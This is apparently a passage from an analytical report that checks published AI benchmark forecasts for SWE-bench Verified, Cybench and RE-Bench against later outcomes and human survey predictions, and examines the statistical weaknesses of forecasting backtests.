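| SWE-bench Verified 90%, best agent | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, simple agent | January 2028 | | by September 2026 |
| Cybench 90%, best agent | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 82% at the end of 2025 |
| RE-Bench 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | by the end of 2025, on five of seven problems |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified, with 93.9%, according to AI Tech Connect's *What the May 2026 board actually says* (2026). An April ranking in Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) already includes that score. The central forecast was therefore about a month early, which looks impressive for one made more than a year ahead.

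The path to 90% differed from the forecast, though. The forecast rose smoothly, passing 87% in January and 90% in March, whereas the actual record score stayed near 81% from November until the spring and then jumped 13 points with a single model. If Anthropic had released that model half a year later, the record would still have reached 90% within the forecast interval.

The forecast for simple agents was more than a year too late. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 95.0% with mini-SWE-agent in Vals AI's tests. By 1 September, ten models had scored at least 92%, led by Claude Opus 5 with 97.0%. Vals AI now considers the benchmark saturated and no longer tests new models on it. Epoch AI labels it flawed, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February.

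The RE-Bench interval spans nearly eight years, so the outcome was very unlikely to fall outside it. It is also uncertain whether Gemini 3 Pro would have scored 1.0 across all seven problems. It would have needed to average about 0.68 on the two missing ones.

### Human forecasters

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey in which people forecast scores on the same three benchmarks. Epoch AI's review covers 421 participants, who predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. About three quarters reported professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the participants were not a cross-section of experts.

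| Benchmark | Outcome | Median person | Pimpale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88% | 87% |
| Cybench | 82% | 62% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 1.1 | 0.73 |

The formula's forecasts were slightly closer to the later scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the median person's forecast was far closer on RE-Bench. People also came close on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (a forecast of 40% against a score of 40.7%), but were too low on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use (60% against 72.6%).

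Many participants had information that the formula did not use. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that later entries were generally more optimistic. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of 413 ranked forecasters answered after the announcement. Some forecasters who predicted high RE-Bench scores argued that the benchmark's problems suited reasoning models. Unlike a curve fitted to older models, a person can allow for such a change immediately.

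That freedom did not help on Cybench. Based on explanations from a few dozen participants, Epoch AI suggests that many expected the tasks to be hard and did not extend the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. The formula extended the trend and came 4 points closer, but it was still 16 points too low. Cybench has 40 tasks, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), so 16 points is equivalent to six or seven tasks.

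Participants' stated uncertainty was about right. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and on average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did. The share was 87% for both SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, and 70% for Cybench.

The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Three forecasts made in different ways were therefore all too high, which suggests that something about the benchmark held scores back in 2025.

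### A near miss close to the ceiling

Faulty problems are one possible explanation. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems), such as tests that require a function name not given in the problem. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%.

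This was not a hard limit, since models scored 94% and more in 2026. Some models may have passed the faulty tests because they had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning drew on release notes that revealed the required name. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. The forecast that scores would pass 90% in 2026 was still correct, but it is weaker evidence that the method can predict programming skill.

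The 6-point error on SWE-bench Verified also looks small partly because the S-curve is flat near the top. The difference between 87% and 80.9% is 0.46 logits, which would have been an 11-point error if the forecast had been 50%. In logits, the Cybench error is 0.85 and the simple-agent error on SWE-bench is 1.04.

Guessing halfway between the record when the survey closed and the maximum score would have been more accurate than the published forecasts for January 2026 on all three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where the record was o3's 71.7%, this rule gives 85.9%, an error of 5 points. On Cybench, where the record was 35%, it gives 67.5%. On RE-Bench, where the record was 0.61 and Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum of 1.67, it gives 1.14. Assuming no change on SWE-bench Verified would have given an error of 9.2 points, only 3 more than the fitted curve.

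A rule that works is easy to find once the outcomes are known, so this one is not a serious alternative to the forecasting method. It also depends on the maximum score for RE-Bench, which is uncertain. Epoch AI calculates a maximum of 1.82 from the individual problems, while the AI Digest puts it at around 2.0, which would raise the rule's guess to 1.3. Still, the comparison shows that a close forecast is weak evidence for a method when the record is already near the maximum. Cybench was a better test because its record was only 35%, which left room for scores to rise by different amounts. The increase forecast for Cybench was about two thirds of the actual increase.

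Finnveden's check on GPT-4 used four benchmarks that were almost saturated, so it has the same weakness. Finnveden had noted in 2022 that nearly solved benchmarks can provide only limited information, and expected newer, harder ones such as MMLU and BIG-bench to be more informative.

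## Can the reported errors tell one method from another?

Only a few outcomes are available so far to check forecasts published in advance, so the case for preferring one method still rests mostly on backtests. Pimpale and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in which the best method had an error of 0.082 and the second best 0.095. Their test is too small to show which of the two is really better. Larger gaps are more credible, especially when they also appear in other datasets.

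### How few models there are

The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues uses 38 models released between March 2023 and September 2024, split into four groups by release date. The oldest group is used only for fitting, which leaves about 28 test models in three windows. One window lasts two months, and all three together cover less than nine months.

The comparison of full forecasting methods measures errors only on frontier models, and there are far fewer of those. In the paper's data table, only four test models (Qwen1.5-32B, Llama-3 70B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B) beat every earlier model on MMLU-Pro, and the same four set the records on BBH. MuSR has at most one such model, because a DeepSeek model from January 2024 kept the record until the end. Across all six benchmarks, the release-date frontier gives about 17 errors from nine models. Rounding in the table hides a few possible ties.

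Suppose a method makes ten independent errors, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and their RMSE is 0.10. The sum of the squared errors is 10 × 0.10² = 0.10. Divided by the true variance, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which falls between 3.25 and 20.48 in 95% of cases. The 95% interval for the method's true RMSE therefore runs from √(0.10 / 20.48) = 0.07 to √(0.10 / 3.25) = 0.18, which is about eight times as wide as the gap between 0.082 and 0.095. If the two methods' errors were independent of each other, each method would need about 180 errors for a gap of that relative size to be significant at the usual 5% level.

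### Paired errors

That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the methods predict the same models. A model that is unusually good for its date makes every date-based forecast too low, and this shared error cancels when the researcher compares the methods model by model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) similarly explains that when two language models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference is smaller if their scores tend to rise and fall together.

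Suppose one method misses the scores of five models by 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 points, and another misses each by one point more. Their RMSEs are 9.1 and 9.9 points, and separate confidence intervals for the two RMSEs would overlap almost entirely, even though the first method was more accurate on all five models. However, if the methods were equally good, one of them would still be more accurate on all five by chance about 6% of the time.

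For normal errors, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between two RMSEs is roughly

√((1 − ρ²) / n)

where n is the number of independent test models and ρ is the correlation between the two methods' errors. The two best methods in the backtest both start from release date and end with an S-curve, so ρ may be high. With ρ = 0.9 and ten models, the second method's true error could be anywhere from 12% lower than the first's to 52% higher. Pairing helps a lot, but not enough for a test of this size.

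With more data, paired comparisons can detect small differences between methods. In Zhu's test, the RMSE with three factors was only 9% lower than with a simple average, a smaller gap than between the two best methods of Pimpale and colleagues. Zhu resampled the paired errors 2,000 times and got a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055 for the difference in mean squared error. Some of the 96 configurations were the same model at different reasoning settings, so Zhu repeated the test with one row per model, and the interval barely changed.

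### Shared families and overlapping benchmarks

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, but models from one developer tend to share their data, their training methods and any mistake in their compute estimates. Of the 28 test models, 24 come from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi-3), so there are probably fewer than 28 independent errors.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model comparisons:

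design effect = 1 + r × (m − 1)

Here m is the average number of observations per cluster and r is the correlation within a cluster. The all-model test has 168 errors, from 28 models on six benchmarks. The models come from eight developers, so m is 21. If squared errors from the same developer have a correlation of 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, the design effect is 7 and the 168 errors carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. The gap in error between compute (0.102) and release date (0.146) would be clearly significant with 168 independent errors. With 24 it would fall just short of significance, unless pairing the two methods' errors on each model and benchmark made the test sensitive enough.

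With so few clusters, even the standard corrections are unreliable. According to *GYROval*, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time when there are 11 to 20 clusters.

Large datasets have the same problem. In the last quarter Zhang and colleagues studied, 1,115 models were further trained from only 17 common base models, so they have at most 17 different values of pre-training compute. Benchmarks also overlap. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their capability scale without adding information.

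### Simple rivals

A low error is evidence of a method's skill only if simple forecasts have higher errors. Two such forecasts are repeating the last best score and extending a straight line through past records. Pimpale and colleagues report neither, but their data table allows a rough reconstruction of both. The forecasts below are for the four MMLU-Pro frontier models, each based only on earlier groups. The S-curve comes from fitting a straight line to the logits of the scores over time, which is close to their direct date method.

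| Model | Actual score | Last best score | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B | 45% | 41% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-3 70B | 52% | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| Qwen2-72B | 54% | 45% | 56% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56% | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| RMSE | | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.052 |

The straight line did best, but four models, three of them from one developer, cannot establish that it is better than an S-curve.

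Across all the benchmarks, the error from forecasting no change from the last best score depends on how one averages. Pooling the 17 squared errors gives an RMSE of 0.11, worse than the best published method's 0.082. Computing an RMSE for each benchmark and window and then averaging gives 0.07, which is better. The paper's description of its averaging could fit either procedure, so it is unclear whether any of the six methods beat this forecast, at least over windows this short.

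Few of the other studies make such a comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested a flat line, and their sigmoid beat it. Epoch AI tested eight curves over time, including a single straight line that no other curve beat on one of four measures. Ho and colleagues extended a straight line but did not test any alternative. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, compared its exponential trend with linear and hyperbolic curves, but only on how well they fit the known data. It rejected more flexible curves because they would overfit data from only 12 frontier models.

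Research on forecasting individual training runs has been more careful about baselines. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can predict such runs. It compares their forecasts with a baseline that repeats the last observed value, as well as with power laws and general-purpose time-series models.

### Choices that can change the ranking

The cutoff date alone can reverse the ranking of the methods. In the table above, repeating the last best score was the worst method on the three earlier models combined, but a researcher who tested only on the newest group would rank it first, with an error of 2 points against 8 and 9 for the two curves.

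Defining the frontier by compute or by date changes which models are on it. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scores 40% on MMLU-Pro. It is on the compute frontier because no model in the data with less scaled compute scores higher, but it is not on the date frontier because Llama-3 70B had already scored 52%. The compute and date forecasts are therefore tested on different models, and pairing their errors requires first choosing a common set.

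Pimpale and colleagues also assume that scores on all six benchmarks can range from 0% to 100%. In the toy example from the first section, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 90% reduces the forecast at 10^26 FLOP from 84% to 80%. The floor may matter more. All 38 models score between 23% and 38% on GPQA, where random guessing gets 25%, so a curve that starts at 0% counts lucky guesses as partial progress.

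Some compute figures in the data are doubtful. The table lists DBRX's total of 132 billion parameters, but the model uses only 36 billion for each token, so its compute is 3.7 times too high. In the toy curve, an error of that size would raise a 50% forecast to 62%. The data include 2 trillion training tokens for OpenChat 3.5 but no figure for the Mistral models, one of which is its base. Such errors affect only the compute forecasts, so they make compute look like a worse predictor than it is.

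The choice of benchmarks may affect the comparison between methods most. In the reconstruction for the last best score, IFEval and MATH Level 5 account for about 86% of the pooled squared error, and two individual errors account for two thirds of it. GPQA contributes almost nothing because its record rose only from 34% to 38%. A ranking of methods by pooled error would mostly reflect how well they predict scores on two of the six benchmarks.

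One of those two had faulty marking. The data table lists Qwen2.5-72B at 1% on MATH Level 5, so the backtest used scores from before Hugging Face's correction. The leaderboard's staff had already revised the maths scores once, but a user, MaziyarPanahi, noticed in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* that the public table and the detailed results still disagreed. In a small test, a single wrong score can greatly raise the RMSE. Nine errors of 8 points and one of 40 have an RMSE of 15 points.

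A method's error also varies between benchmarks that are graded correctly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, a sigmoid fitted to the first 80,000 steps of a training run had an error at 1.4 million steps of 0.11 on HellaSwag and 0.02 on Winogrande. Leaving out the less predictable benchmarks, as some of the single-recipe studies did, would lower the error of almost any curve.

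### What the public record cannot join

More models would help, but the necessary records often do not exist for frontier systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public evidence on 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon at 50% reliability. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. All 35 open systems had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon.

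Which data are missing depends on what developers tend to disclose, so the seven complete cases are not a random sample. The audit is also not exhaustive, and pairing compute with ordinary benchmark scores would yield more complete cases. But forecasts matter most for agent tasks, and a compute backtest on those tasks would have even less data than the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues.

New benchmark versions can also distort a trend. Costa compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon on seven systems measured with both. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. An eightfold increase on the old version would appear as roughly a twelvefold increase on the new one. Joining the two series without adjusting for this would make progress appear to speed up solely because the test changed.

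Across six systems, the slope between MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores was 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in percentages. A sample this small can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both benchmarks.

### Agreement across datasets

A defender of the existing studies can reply that if the same kind of predictor does best in several weak tests on different models and benchmarks, luck is a poor explanation, even if no single test is decisive.

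This reply works well for the claim that a model's other benchmark scores predict better than compute or release date. Ruan and colleagues found this on open models with older benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues on the second leaderboard, and Zhu on frontier models in July 2026. If neither kind of predictor were better, three independent tests would all favour benchmark scores one time in eight. That alone is weak evidence, but the gaps were also large, often a third of the error or more.

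The tests are not fully independent, since the first two share several model families. Costa found an extreme case of this in the audit, where 73% of the quantitative results came from one METR programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the audit's evidence was equivalent to fewer than two equally sized sources.

The reply does not help when two methods have similar errors. Only one backtest compares the route from date through PC-1 with the route from date through Elo, so there is no second result to check it against. The same is true of the small gap between compute and date on the direct frontier routes.

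### A backtest that could separate the methods

A better test would need a complete, public plan written before anyone computes an error. The plan would fix the benchmarks, their floors and ceilings, the frontier rule, the cutoffs, the averaging formula and the competing methods. Zhu's plan did not fix the learning method for the main comparison, although the result depended on it. Another of Zhu's hypotheses required a drop of 15 percentage points after adjusting for release date. The drop was 14.9 points when each reasoning setting counted as a separate model and 24.1 when each base model counted once. Readers could see how much the result depended on how models were counted because the plan and its thresholds were public.

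The researcher would then pick several cutoffs, perhaps one per quarter over three years, and forecast the same lengths of time ahead from each, such as six months and a year. Every method would use only the scores, ratings and compute estimates available at the cutoff, and would predict scores for the same models. To allow for compute errors, the researcher could repeat the test with compute values drawn from the 90% intervals of Epoch AI's confidence grades. The researcher would need to do the same for capability scores, and Epoch AI moved its Capabilities Index to a Bayesian model in November 2026 partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. When a benchmark changes version, a few dozen models should be tested on both versions.

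The main result would be the difference in squared error between two methods on each model, with a confidence interval. The researcher would compute the interval by resampling whole developers rather than single scores. This keeps together related models, overlapping benchmarks, and forecasts of the same model from neighbouring cutoffs. Each method should also give a range for every forecast, so that readers can check how often the outcome falls inside it.

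The formula for paired errors gives a rough estimate of how many models a test would need. An 80% chance of detecting a gap like that between errors of 0.082 and 0.095 would require about 70 independent models if the two methods' errors had a correlation of 0.9, and about 270 if the correlation were 0.5. The date frontier in the existing backtest had nine models, which were not independent.
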